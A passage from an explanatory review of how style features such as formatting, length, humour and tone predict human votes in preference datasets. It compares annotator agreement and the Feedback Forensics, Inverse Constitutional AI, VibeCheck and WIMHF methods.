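They collected these from research on model quirks and annotator biases, online discussions of models' personalities, and tools that find differences automatically. One criterion for inclusion was that a trait had performed well in their own experiments. This makes the list useful, but the share of listed traits with a clear effect is therefore weak evidence about style features in general.

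### Relevance, kappa and strength

The toolkit calculates three numbers for each trait. Relevance is the share of response pairs in which the annotator picked one response over the other:

relevance = pairs with a label of A or B / all pairs

Cohen's kappa measures how well the trait labels agree with the votes in those pairs, compared with chance:

kappa = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

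It is 1 if the response with more of the trait always wins, 0 if it wins half the time and −1 if it always loses. Findeis and colleagues fix chance agreement at 0.5, which simplifies the formula to:

kappa = 2 × agreement − 1

The usual version of kappa estimates chance agreement from how often each labeller picks the first or the second response. That makes sense if both labellers see the responses in the same order, because two people who nearly always pick the first response will often agree by accident. But the toolkit shuffles each pair before showing it to the annotator, so a habit of picking the first response can't raise agreement with the stored labels.

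The usual version of kappa would make it impossible to study a model's style. Suppose the dataset always stores the target model's response first, and the annotator finds that response friendlier in 80% of pairs. Because the model label is always the first response, the observed agreement and the estimated chance agreement are both 80%. Kappa is therefore zero, and it would be zero however friendly the model was.

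Strength combines the two measures:

strength = kappa × relevance

Put more simply, strength is the number of pairs in which the response with more of the trait wins, minus the number in which it loses, as a share of all pairs in the dataset. A strength of 0.17 means 17 more wins than losses per 100 pairs, including pairs where the trait doesn't apply.

### Why humour has a strength near zero

The next table shows these measures for 10,000 English Chatbot Arena conversations collected between June and August 2024. The win rates are calculated from kappa. The numbers of pairs for verbosity, friendliness, humour and emojis are approximate because they come from rounded relevance figures.

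| Trait | Pairs where it applies | Wins for the response with more of it | Kappa | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 7,082 | 62% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 9,600 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Friendlier tone | 3,600 | 53% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| More humour | 500 | 69% | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| More emojis | 200 | 54% | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| More offensive | 70 | 87% | 0.74 | 0.005 |

Structured formatting applies in 7,082 of the 10,000 pairs. The response with more of it wins about 4,391 and loses 2,691, a difference of 1,700, or 0.17 of all pairs.

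Offensiveness has a much higher kappa, but it applies in only 70 pairs. The more offensive response wins 61 and loses 9, a difference of 52, so its strength is 0.005. Ranking by kappa alone would put offensiveness first for Arena, which would misrepresent what its voters usually reward. Some of the votes for more offensive responses may come from "Roast me" prompts.

Humour and friendliness both have a strength of 0.02, but for different reasons. Responses differ in friendliness in over a third of pairs, but this barely predicts the winner. They differ in humour in only one pair in 20, but in those pairs the funnier response wins 69% of the time, a stronger link than for formatting or length. Looking only at strength would therefore understate how much Arena's voters care about humour.

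The annotator probably detects a difference in humour mostly when the user has asked for something funny, so the high win rate does not mean that adding jokes to every answer would help. A joke in an answer about a tax return, for example, might make that answer less likely to be preferred.

Emojis are rare in this data, and there is little sign that voters like them when they do appear. Their win rate of 54% in about 200 pairs is well within what chance could produce. This fits the near-zero emoji coefficient that Chen and colleagues found with regression.

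Unlike that regression, strength does not control for the models' identities or for other style features. The toolkit measures each trait separately, so strength is closer to a comparison of averages than to a style coefficient.

### Checking the annotator against people

All these numbers depend on whether the AI annotator's labels match what people would say. To check this, two authors labelled 101 Arena pairs for ten traits without seeing the AI labels. In the first version by Findeis and colleagues, only one author had done so. For each trait, the labellers first decided whether it applied to the pair, and then which response showed it more.

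The researchers combined the two people's labels, counting a trait as applicable if at least one person had picked a response and the two had not picked opposite ones. The table compares these combined labels with those from four AI models, averaged over the ten traits. Choice agreement covers only pairs where the trait applied according to both the combined labels and the model. In the rows with three votes, the model labelled each pair three times, and its label counted only if all three were the same.

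| Annotator | Agreement on whether a trait applies | Choice agreement | Lowest choice agreement for a trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, three votes | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, three votes | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5-mini, three votes | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, three votes | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one vote | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| The two people with each other | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

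Findeis and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash with one vote for most of their experiments because three votes cost three times as much. The choice agreement that applies to most of their results is therefore 0.88, the same as between the two people, not the 0.95 from three votes. Some of the gain from extra votes probably comes from dropping hard cases, since the toolkit treats a split vote as "does not apply".

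Agreement varies widely between traits. With one vote, Gemini's choices matched the human labels in 95% of cases for verbosity and 89% for structured formatting, but only 64% for factual correctness, where the two people agreed with each other 90% of the time. Gemini's labels for factual correctness also tend to coincide with its labels for structure, length, examples and confidence. These traits may really occur together, but the researchers warn that Gemini's own biases could exaggerate the link. It may be more likely to label an answer as more correct because the answer is well organized and confident.

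The two labellers found it harder to agree on whether a trait applied at all. For politeness, they gave the same answer in 78% of pairs, but kappa, this time with chance agreement estimated from each person's labels, is only 0.09, which implies that they would have agreed about 76% of the time by chance. Kappa is 0.10 for confident statements and averages 0.34 across the ten traits. It tends to be low for very rare or very common traits, so these figures reflect more than confusion, but the labellers also reported that applicability was often the more ambiguous decision.

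This weakness affects strength because relevance is one of the two factors in the formula. In the Arena data, Gemini labels one response as more verbose in 96% of pairs but labels one as more concise in only 47%, although a pair with a wordier response should normally have a more concise one too. The kappas are similar in size, at 0.16 for verbosity and −0.20 for conciseness, yet the strengths are 0.16 and −0.09. Most of this gap comes from how often the annotator decided that each description applied.

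Other AI judges also differ from people in how often they call a tie. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people judged which system in a pair of conversations would satisfy the user more. They answered "about the same" in 22% of ratings, while GPT-5-mini called a tie for 7.4% of pairs and Gemma 4 for 0.6%. With ties left out, the AI judges agreed with people 76% of the time, compared with 65% between two people. As in the Arena test, the judges did well when there was a clear difference to judge.

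The Arena test also omits many of the traits that AI annotators are useful for measuring. Its ten traits were the five most and five least favoured in an earlier analysis with GPT-4o-mini. They included politeness and an avoidant tone, but not friendliness, humour, enthusiasm or casual language. The evidence that Gemini's labels match human judgment on those four traits is therefore indirect. The sample of 101 pairs also contains few examples of rare traits. Gemini labels 7% of pairs in the full Arena sample as differing in refusals, which would be about seven pairs here, so its perfect choice agreement on refusals is not very informative.

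### Changing the annotator

A Gemini model might also label responses from Gemini models differently from other models' responses. To test this, Findeis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 repeat the labelling for a comparison of ten models. Each model had answered the same 500 prompts, and the annotator compared every answer with GPT-4o's. A positive strength means the model shows a trait more than GPT-4o does.

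The two annotators may differ in general, for example because one labels responses as humorous more often. To separate such differences from any special treatment of an annotator's own model family, the researchers subtracted the strength according to Claude from the strength according to Gemini for each model. They then averaged these gaps within each family and used the three GPT models as a baseline, since neither annotator is a GPT model.

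For "uses more casual language", the annotators disagree most about the GPT models, with an average gap of −0.33, compared with −0.07 for Gemini models and −0.14 for Claude models. Relative to the GPT baseline, the gap is +0.26 for Gemini and +0.19 for Claude. If each annotator gave higher values to its own family, the Gemini figure would be positive and the Claude figure negative. Both are positive, so own-family bias is not the main explanation.

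The annotators disagree most clearly on GPT-5.1-Chat, whose strength for casual language is 0.03 according to Gemini and 0.63 according to Claude. Strength can't exceed relevance, so Claude must have marked a difference in casualness in at least 63% of the pairs. Gemini probably marked one much less often, though it labelled the same model's responses as less formal than GPT-4o's, with a strength of −0.39. The annotators seem to differ in how informal a response must be before they label it casual. An earlier version of the paper used this trait in its main chart of model styles, but the researchers replaced it because of the disagreement.

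Across all 40 traits, changing the annotator typically shifts the difference between two families by about 0.1. The largest shift is 0.54, between Gemini and GPT models on "provides conclusions without full reasoning". The shifts nearly cancel out on average. Findeis and colleagues say they cannot tell whether an annotator favours its own family or interprets a trait in a way that happens to suit its family's style.

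The results for individual models show which traits are most sensitive. The table below gives the model on which the annotators differ most for each trait.

| Trait | Model | Strength according to Gemini | Strength according to Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| More emojis | GPT-5-Chat | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| More verbose | GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | −0.68 |
| Friendlier tone | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.09 | 0.22 |
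| More humour | GPT-5.3-Chat | 0.03 | 0.46 |
| More casual language | GPT-5.1-Chat | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| More polite | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.47 | −0.22 |

The annotators agree closely on emojis and length, which a program could count. They differ much more on tone. Gemini rates Gemini 2.5 Pro as considerably more polite than GPT-4o, while Claude rates it as less polite.

Such reversals are unusual. Where both annotators found a statistically significant difference from GPT-4o, they agreed on its direction 95.5% of the time. They also ranked the ten models similarly on most traits, with a median rank correlation of 0.83. Resampling one annotator's labels gave a correlation of 0.93, so chance alone would keep the correlation between annotators below 1.

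In a much larger test, *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI judges often agree on which response shows more of an attribute. Twenty-one language models compared about 50,000 response pairs on 87 attributes. On average, two models agreed on these comparisons 88% of the time, but they agreed on which response was better overall only 74% of the time. For one pair of home workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over which was better, yet all 19 said the same plan was more specific.

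But the 88% includes only cases where both models made a definite choice and kept it when the responses were swapped. It leaves out disagreements over whether an attribute applies, which gave the human labellers in the Arena test the most trouble. Cao and colleagues also tested each attribute separately, with the responses in both orders, whereas Feedback Forensics covers many traits at once and normally shows each pair once.

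### What one annotator can establish

Findeis and colleagues repeated the labelling only for their comparison of models, so they have not directly tested how much a second annotator from another family would change the preferences they find in votes, but another of their experiments gives some indication. With GPT-4o-mini as the annotator on 1,000 pairs from MultiPref, the strength of structured formatting in expert votes was 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.17). With Gemini on all 10,000 pairs, it was 0.22 or 0.23, depending on the set of expert votes. The direction is the same, but the size is very different, and the smaller sample is unlikely to explain all of the difference.

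The confidence intervals do not cover this kind of error. They come from resampling the response pairs, so they show how much a result depends on which pairs are in the dataset. They treat every label as correct. For friendliness on Arena, the estimated strength is 0.02, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.03. The interval excludes zero, but another annotator could easily move the estimate by more than that.

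Labels from a single annotator are therefore good evidence that Arena's voters tend to choose the more structured response, because the trait is common, the effect is large and people mostly agree with the labels. They are weak evidence that voters have even a slight preference for friendliness, or that one model family is 0.1 more polite than another. Findeis and colleagues recommend using an annotator from another model family to confirm a difference between families on a single trait, and reading some of the response pairs.

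## Finding style features that nobody named in advance

A fixed list of traits can reveal only preferences about the traits on it. Findeis and colleagues call their own list of 40 "necessarily incomplete", and it lacks some traits that few people would think to include. One is mentioning goblins, which OpenAI's models did excessively after a flaw in their personality training. Another is emphasizing environmental sustainability. Movva and colleagues found that raters in the Community Alignment dataset usually reject the response that does this.

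Three methods search for such features automatically. Inverse Constitutional AI asks a language model to explain individual votes. VibeCheck asks one to describe how two models' responses differ. What's In My Human Feedback (WIMHF) uses a small neural network to find recurring differences, then asks a language model to describe them.

### Inverse Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI is a training method in which a language model judges responses according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, work in the opposite direction. They start with the judgments and look for a short list of principles that would let a language model reproduce them:

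choose c to maximize agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with at most n principles in c

Here c is the constitution, p_o are the original votes and p_M(c) are the votes that language model M casts when it follows c. Agreement is the share of votes that match. The search has five steps:

1. Show a language model one response pair and the vote, and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
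2. Turn each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and group principles with similar embeddings.
3. Pick one principle from each group at random, because the same idea usually comes up many times.
4. For every pair, ask a language model which response each principle favours, or whether the principle is irrelevant.
5. Drop principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs or don't help to predict the votes. Rank the others by the number of votes they get right minus the number they get wrong, and keep the top few.

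Feedback Forensics, which has the same lead author, reuses most of these steps. Its strength metric is right minus wrong, divided by the total number of pairs, so ranking by strength gives the same order as ranking by right minus wrong.

The principles that the language model proposes in step 1 are guesses, since a single vote doesn't show why the rater cast it, so the method depends heavily on the later testing. Findeis and colleagues checked this on 30 artificial pairs that followed three arbitrary rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. With a constitution from the full method, GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced 87% of the votes. When they skipped the testing and filtering and chose principles at random, it reproduced 52%, about the rate expected by chance.

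Ordinary votes make a poor test of a constitution because language models already agree with most of them. GPT-4o predicted a set of human votes from AlpacaEval about as well without a constitution as with one. The researchers therefore reversed all the votes, extracted a constitution from 65 of them and tested it on another 65. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed votes on its own and with 66% when it followed the constitution. The constitution therefore contained information about the votes, but following it still gave the wrong answer on about a third of them.

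### How the wording of a principle can mislead

To look for biases, the researchers generated 400 principles from 1,000 Arena and PRISM pairs and picked out the suspicious ones by hand. GPT-4o-mini then applied the selected principles to about 13,000 pairs. The table shows some of the results for 5,115 Arena pairs.

| Principle: select the response that... | Pairs where it applies | Votes it gets right |
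|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy and lacks brevity | 97.1% | 57.1% |
| is more concise and structured | 95.5% | 42.9% |
| feels more casual and friendly | 61.2% | 43.3% |
| provides a numbered list format | 45.5% | 62.3% |
| is overly general and vague | 9.6% | 26.8% |

The principle in the top row applied to 97% of Arena pairs, which can't all contain an overly long response, so GPT-4o-mini was probably just picking the longer one. The figures are almost the same as those in Feedback Forensics, where "is more verbose" applied to 96% of pairs in another Arena sample and predicted 58% of votes. The word "overly" came from the language model that wrote the principle, and the votes don't show that people like responses that are too long.

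The principle "More concise and structured" combines two features with opposite effects. In the Feedback Forensics data, the more structured response usually wins and the more concise one usually loses. The principle predicts only 43% of votes correctly, so the annotator probably gave more weight to "concise". Someone who saw only this result could wrongly conclude that voters dislike structure.

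The result for "casual and friendly" is harder to explain. In Feedback Forensics, friendlier and more casual responses each win slightly more often than they lose on Arena, while here the casual and friendly response loses 57% of the time. The samples, annotators and wording all differ, and any of these could explain the difference. A discovered principle therefore needs the same checks as one from a fixed list.

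### VibeCheck

*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) starts with two models instead of a set of votes. It defines a "vibe" as an axis along which two texts can perceptibly differ, such as from formal to friendly.

GPT-4o reads the two models' responses to several prompts at a time, usually five, and lists the axes on which they differ. This makes recurring differences easier to notice than reading one pair of responses at a time, as Inverse Constitutional AI does. GPT-4o then merges similar axes and keeps about ten.

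Next, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3 70B judge which response in each pair is higher on each axis. Both see every pair twice, with the responses in either order, and an answer that changes with the order counts as a tie. Combining their answers gives a score of 1 if model A's response is higher, −1 if model B's is higher and 0 if neither is. Dunlap and colleagues use these scores to assess an axis in three ways:

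- It is well defined if the two judges agree about it. The method drops axes with a Cohen's kappa below 0.2.
- It is differentiating if one model is consistently higher. The measure is the average score over all pairs, and the method drops axes that score below 0.05.
- It is user-aligned if it helps to predict which response people preferred. The researchers measure this with a logistic regression on all the axes together.

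The average score is the same calculation as strength in Feedback Forensics, with a model's identity as the label to explain.

VibeCheck measures whether an axis predicts preferences but keeps the axes that don't. Because the prompt asks for useful axes, Dunlap and colleagues assume that the axes will matter to users. The threshold for agreement between judges is also low. In the Arena comparison, kappa for personal pronoun use is only 0.32, although a program could count the pronouns.

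After scoring, a second regression uses the axes to predict which model wrote which response. The researchers then give GPT-4o the pairs that the regression got wrong, and it proposes new axes. They usually run three rounds in total. This loop makes the list better at telling models apart, and any improvement in predicting preferences is a by-product.

### VibeCheck's accuracy

The main test compares Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus on Arena, using 839 pairs to find the axes and another 839 to test them. The axes predicted which model wrote a response with 80% accuracy and the human vote with 61% accuracy.

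For comparison, Dunlap and colleagues asked GPT-4o to name ten common ways language models differ, without showing it any responses. Using this fixed list, they identified the model 72% of the time and also predicted 61% of the votes. Discovering features therefore helped tell the models apart but not predict preferences. In the paper's introduction, they claim an improvement in both, which these results don't support.

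VibeCheck also covers three other tasks, using GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of human raters. The last column of the table shows how often the more popular model won, which is the accuracy of always picking that model.

| Comparison | Identifies the model | Predicts the preference | Wins for the more popular model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena: Llama 3 70B with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus | 80% | 61% | 50% |
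| News summaries: Command X with TNLG v2 | 71% | 61% | 71% |
| Maths: GPT-4o with Llama 3 405B | 97% | 73% | 76% |
| Image captions: GPT-4V with Gemini 1.5 Flash | 99% | 89% | 80% |

The axes predicted preferences with 73% accuracy for maths, higher than on Arena, but always picking GPT-4o would have been right about 76% of the time. Always picking the more popular model would also have beaten the axes on the summaries. The axes did better than this baseline only on Arena and the captions.

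In another test, the researchers compared VibeCheck's findings with those of an earlier study in which 200 people read answers by humans and by ChatGPT. That study produced ten observations, and VibeCheck found a counterpart to eight of them. Some matches are loose, such as the pairing of VibeCheck's "includes disclaimers about advice limitations" with the observation that ChatGPT refuses to answer questions outside its knowledge. Three of VibeCheck's ten axes corresponded to the same observation, that ChatGPT's answers are longer and more detailed.

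VibeCheck missed that ChatGPT sometimes makes up facts and that people go off topic more often than it does. Dunlap and colleagues attribute this to the GPT model that proposed the axes, because it probably shares these weaknesses. Automatic discovery can therefore miss differences too, since a language model can't propose one that it doesn't detect.

### What's In My Human Feedback

Movva and colleagues reduce this dependence by finding the features before a language model describes them. They use an OpenAI model to turn each response into an embedding of 1,536 numbers and then subtract one embedding from the other:

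e_Δ = e_A − e_B

The result represents how the two responses differ in meaning and style, but its individual numbers have no obvious interpretation. A sparse autoencoder makes it easier to interpret. This is a small neural network trained to compress its input into a set of features and rebuild the input from them. "Sparse" means that it may use only a few features at a time. Here it has 32 features, of which about four are nonzero for an average pair.

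To rebuild thousands of different pairs from so few active features, the network has to learn differences that recur across pairs. It might represent one pair as 1.8 on a feature for bulleted lists, −0.9 on a feature for jokes and zero on nearly every other feature. The positive sign means response A has more lists, and the negative sign means response B has more jokes. The network is trained without the votes, so its features describe a dataset's measurable preferences.

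It doesn't take the prompts as input either. Movva and colleagues found that adding them improved predictions of the votes only slightly on average, perhaps because a response often reveals what the user asked for. The improvement was larger on HH-RLHF.

To name a feature, GPT-5 reads five pairs of responses in which the feature is especially strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times, with different pairs each time. For each description, GPT-5-mini then reads 300 other pairs and marks which response fits the description better, or neither. A description's fidelity is the correlation between these labels and the feature's values. The researchers keep the description with the highest fidelity, and discard the feature if that correlation is not statistically significant.

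About 20 of the 32 features pass this test in an average dataset. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, a standard way to summarize data with fewer numbers, only about five did. The autoencoder's average fidelity is just 0.33, partly because three labels can't closely match a continuous value. A description is therefore a rough guide to its feature, and the researchers recommend reading examples before relying on it.

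The number of features is a matter of judgment. In Community Alignment, the network found 72 distinct features when it had 128 in total, and 24 when it had 32. But a larger share of the 128 overlapped, and across datasets the extra features did not improve predictions of the votes.

### The change in win rate

The last step uses a separate logistic regression for each feature to find the expressed preferences:

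log-odds that A wins = α + βz + γx

Here z is the feature's value, x is the difference in word count, included to control for length, and α is a constant. Unlike Arena's style control, the regression has no terms for the models' strengths, so a feature's estimated effect can reflect the quality of the models that use it.

Because β is hard to interpret, Movva and colleagues also report a change in win rate. They drop the pairs where the feature is zero and replace z with 1 if response A has more of the feature and 0 if response B does. After fitting the regression again, they calculate:

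change in win rate = average of [σ(α + β + γx) − σ(α + γx)]

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. The formula gives A's predicted chance of winning when A has more of the feature, minus its chance when B does, with the difference in length unchanged.

Suppose the responses are equally long, α is −0.4 and β is 0.8. A's chance of winning is 60% if A has more of the feature and 40% if B does, so the change in win rate is 20 percentage points. Because the researchers shuffle the order of the responses, a change of 20 points means that the response with more of the feature wins 60% of the time, not 70%.

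On Arena, the change for Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold text is +19 points, so the more formatted response wins about 60% of the time at equal length. Feedback Forensics reported a similar 62% for structured formatting, but did not control for length.

In Community Alignment, the change for sustainability is −34 points, so the response that emphasizes it more wins only about 33% of the time. Most of these annotators describe themselves as politically left or centre, so hostility to the topic is an unlikely explanation. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was not relevant to the prompts.

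### How much the discovered features explain

Movva and colleagues tested whether the 32 feature values could predict votes. They measured this with AUC, as in Liu's regression. AUC is how often a model ranks a win above a loss, and guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 across five datasets, while a reward model they trained on the full text reached 0.766.

| Dataset | Discovered features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's gain over guessing |
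|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

On average, the features captured 67% of what the reward model had learned. The low figure for HH-RLHF fits the finding that the prompt matters more in that dataset. Many of the features concern content, so the high figure for Arena, 93%, is not the share of its votes that depend on style. The researchers had also removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding questions, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right.

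Raters in Community Alignment also explained their choices in writing. For 5,000 pairs, an AI judge checked whether the rater's explanation matched any of the four most active features. It found a match for 60.4% of explanations, compared with 33.3% when it was given four random inactive features instead. Many matches therefore reflect broad descriptions or a lenient judge, but the 27-point gap is far too large to be chance.

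Three machine learning researchers from outside the project rated the 47 most important features. By the median rating, all 47 were interpretable and 41 would help someone understand what people prefer. Movva and colleagues call this a basic "sniff test", which is fair because the raters judged whether the descriptions were clear and useful, not whether they were true.

### Comparing the methods

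Movva and colleagues compared WIMHF with Inverse Constitutional AI on five datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, which focuses on safety. They took the top ten features from each method on each dataset and counted how many significantly predicted votes after controlling for length. They then repeated the count with both methods' features in one regression.

| Dataset | WIMHF, separate | Inverse Constitutional AI, separate | WIMHF, joint | Inverse Constitutional AI, joint |
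|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Community Alignment | 9 | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| HH-RLHF | 9 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 8 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| Reddit | 10 | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| Total out of 50 | 43 | 28 | 34 | 21 |

WIMHF did better overall, but Inverse Constitutional AI did better in the joint test on PKU-SafeRLHF. The count also favours methods whose features don't overlap. If two principles both describe detailed answers, each may lose significance when the other is in the regression, even though both describe the votes correctly.

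Inverse Constitutional AI's top ten principles for Arena did not include the preference for Markdown or the strong preference against refusals. The list tended to contain general principles such as "addresses the user's request with creativity and clarity". Refusals may be missing because Inverse Constitutional AI drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. Gemini marked a difference in refusals in only 7% of Arena pairs for Feedback Forensics.

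In an appendix to *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis and colleagues ran their toolkit alongside Inverse Constitutional AI and VibeCheck on the same 1,000 MultiPref pairs, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They analysed expert and non-expert votes separately. Inverse Constitutional AI tested 400 principles on each set of votes and kept three for the experts and five for the non-experts. The resulting constitutions did not help the judge reproduce the votes. However, the two discovery methods found traits that may be missing from the toolkit's list of 40, including level of detail, completeness and technical complexity.

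The researchers then turned off VibeCheck's discovery step and gave it ten traits from their own list. For eight of them, the two tools agreed on whether people preferred the trait. They disagreed on length, with Feedback Forensics measuring a strength of 0.23 for verbosity and VibeCheck almost exactly zero. VibeCheck is probably wrong here, because Feedback Forensics also found a clear preference for longer responses in the full MultiPref dataset, using a different annotator. The researchers don't explain the failure, but VibeCheck had to use trait descriptions that they wrote, which may not have suited it.

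The developers of one of the tools ran each of these comparisons and chose the measure of success. Movva and colleagues counted distinct significant features, which their method aims to produce. Findeis and colleagues emphasized comparability across datasets, a criterion that favours a fixed list. They also gave VibeCheck one round of discovery instead of its usual three. Neither comparison includes both VibeCheck and WIMHF. The results are better evidence of how the methods differ than of which is best.

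### Why the labels change from run to run

In the MultiPref test, VibeCheck found "Depth of Content" and "Safety Considerations" in the expert votes, and "Content Depth" and "Safety Awareness" in the non-expert votes. No name appeared in both of VibeCheck's lists, or in both of Inverse Constitutional AI's. These pairs of names probably describe the same features, but a program that compares names would find no matches.

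Some of this variation comes from chance. VibeCheck gives its proposer only about 20 prompts per round, Inverse Constitutional AI picks a random principle from each group, and language models word the same idea differently each time.

Several explanations can fit the same votes. If the winning responses tend to be longer, more detailed and better organized, a language model can describe them in any of these ways and predict many of the same votes. Findeis and colleagues compare this to the Rashomon effect, the statistician Leo Breiman's name for cases where very different models fit the same data equally well. Of six runs on the AlpacaEval votes, three produced a constitution that included a principle favouring wordy or redundant responses. The absence of a feature from one run is therefore weak evidence that raters don't care about it.

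WIMHF appears more stable because the autoencoder learns from all the pairs rather than a small sample. Movva and colleagues trained it twice on HH-RLHF with different random starting points. One run produced the feature "asks for more details or clarification instead of giving substantive advice", and the other "asks clarifying questions instead of directly providing substantive information". Switching to another embedding model also gave similar features. But the researchers show only a few matched examples. They matched each feature to the nearest one in the other run, so every feature got a match, even if a poor one, and they don't report how many had no real counterpart.

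The practical solution is to run discovery once and then apply the same feature descriptions, word for word, to all the data. Movva and colleagues did this to compare preferences across datasets, and found that some preferences conflicted. They chose 12 of the discovered features and had GPT-5-mini label up to 10,000 pairs from each dataset for all 12. Feedback Forensics similarly takes some of its 40 traits from earlier runs of Inverse Constitutional AI and VibeCheck.

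## How style preferences change with the task and the dataset

A preference for bold text or jokes may hold for one kind of prompt but not another, or in one dataset but not another. If voters on a website reward jokes in poems but not in answers about code, the task is the likely reason. Differences between datasets are harder to explain because the prompts, responses and raters usually all differ. If jokes do well on that website but badly in a dataset from recruited annotators, the annotators may dislike jokes, they may have asked about more serious subjects, or the models' jokes may have been worse.

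### Four kinds of task in HelpSteer3-Preference

Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference is divided into general, STEM, coding and multilingual tasks. Wang and colleagues measured response length and formatting in each part. For coding tasks, they left code blocks out of the formatting counts because # marks a heading in Markdown but a comment in Python. Each table cell gives the average for chosen responses, then for rejected ones.

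| | General | STEM | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (characters) | 1,803 / 1,659 | 1,785 / 1,614 | 2,285 / 1,914 | 1,130 / 1,091 |
| Headings | 0.12 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.12 | 0.29 / 0.13 | 0.33 / 0.09 |
| Bold markers | 3.5 / 2.3 | 4.3 / 3.0 | 2.8 / 1.7 | 3.0 / 1.7 |
| List items | 5.6 / 4.9 | 7.2 / 6.1 | 5.8 / 4.4 | 6.2 / 5.8 |

Chosen responses have more of every feature than rejected ones in every part of the dataset, but the gaps vary. They are 8.7% longer for general tasks, 10.6% for STEM, 19.4% for code and 3.6% for multilingual tasks.

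Percentage differences are misleading for headings because headings are rare. In the multilingual part, chosen responses have 263% more headings than rejected ones, but this is the difference between about one heading per three responses and one per 11. Dividing each gap by the feature's standard deviation makes the features easier to compare.

| Gap in standard deviations | General | STEM | Code | Multilingual |
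|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Headings | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Bold markers | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| List items | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

On this scale, the gap in bold text is about the same for all four kinds of task, while the gaps in length and lists depend heavily on the task. These are still comparisons of averages, so they don't separate the effect of one feature from the effects of other features or of the models that use it.

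The large length gap for code may partly reflect the annotators' instructions. Wang and colleagues told the coding annotators to check whether programs had enough comments to be readable, and comments make a response longer.

The small gap for multilingual tasks may also come from differences in the annotators or the prompts. A different company supplied the annotators for these tasks, and they more often called one response only slightly better. The prompts date from before April 2023 and may have been easier, which would leave less difference between good and bad responses. But neither explanation fits the gap in bold text, which is as large for multilingual tasks as for code.

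Another possibility is that counting characters hides a preference for longer responses. Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which need fewer characters than English, make up nearly half of the multilingual part. Annotators had instructions to penalize responses in the wrong language. If a model answers a Chinese question in English, its response will probably be longer in characters and will probably lose, which raises the average length of the rejected responses.

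General and STEM tasks offer the fairest comparison, because their prompts come from the same collection of conversations and the same company managed both groups of annotators. The groups differed mainly in that STEM annotators needed a relevant degree. The gaps for the two kinds of task are similar on all four features. The larger contrasts in the table involve code and multilingual tasks, where the prompt source and the guidelines also changed.

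### STEM and writing prompts on Arena

Dunlap and colleagues compared tasks within one dataset of Arena matchups between Llama 3 70B and either GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus. They used GPT-4o-mini to sort the prompts into STEM, which included coding, and writing, which included creative writing, humanities questions and general chat. They then scored the resulting 693 STEM pairs and 555 writing pairs on the same ten axes.

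Humour and expressive emotion were associated with winning on writing prompts and losing on STEM prompts. Logical rigour was the strongest predictor for STEM and hardly mattered for writing. The result for formality is unclear because Dunlap and colleagues list it in the main text among the traits that help in writing and hurt in STEM, but list detailed explanations instead in the caption for the same results. They also scored confident language and conciseness, but did not conclude whether preferences for these differ between the tasks.

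The choice of models could have produced the reversal for humour, though the reversal sounds plausible. Llama was the funnier model, and it won 57% of the writing matchups but only 44% of the STEM ones. The regression doesn't control for which model wrote a response. If voters ignored the jokes but liked Llama's stories and GPT-4's code for other reasons, humour would still appear to help with writing and hurt with STEM, because the funnier responses were more likely to be Llama's.

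Dunlap and colleagues also argue, on weak evidence, that style influences votes more on writing prompts. The ten axes predicted 59% of votes on writing prompts and 58% on STEM prompts, while always picking the more popular side would have predicted about 57% and 56%. Axes from one round of automatic discovery predicted 61% and 56%. The test sets had only 277 and 347 pairs, so the five-point gap could easily be chance.

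The models' styles appear to differ less on STEM prompts than on writing prompts. Using the ten axes, the researchers identified which model wrote a response 75% of the time for writing and 66% for STEM. When they searched for new axes, they found ten for writing that separated the models well enough to keep, including humour, empathy and imaginative storytelling. They found only seven for STEM, including error handling in code and the use of jargon. Voters on STEM prompts therefore had fewer chances to express a preference about tone.

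Web search may be different again, as LMArena suspected when it dropped style control from its search leaderboard.

### Maths solutions and news summaries

For maths and news summaries, Dunlap and colleagues used AI judges instead of voters. They kept only maths problems that both GPT-4o and Llama 3 405B had solved correctly, so wrong answers could not explain why the judges usually preferred GPT-4o's solutions.

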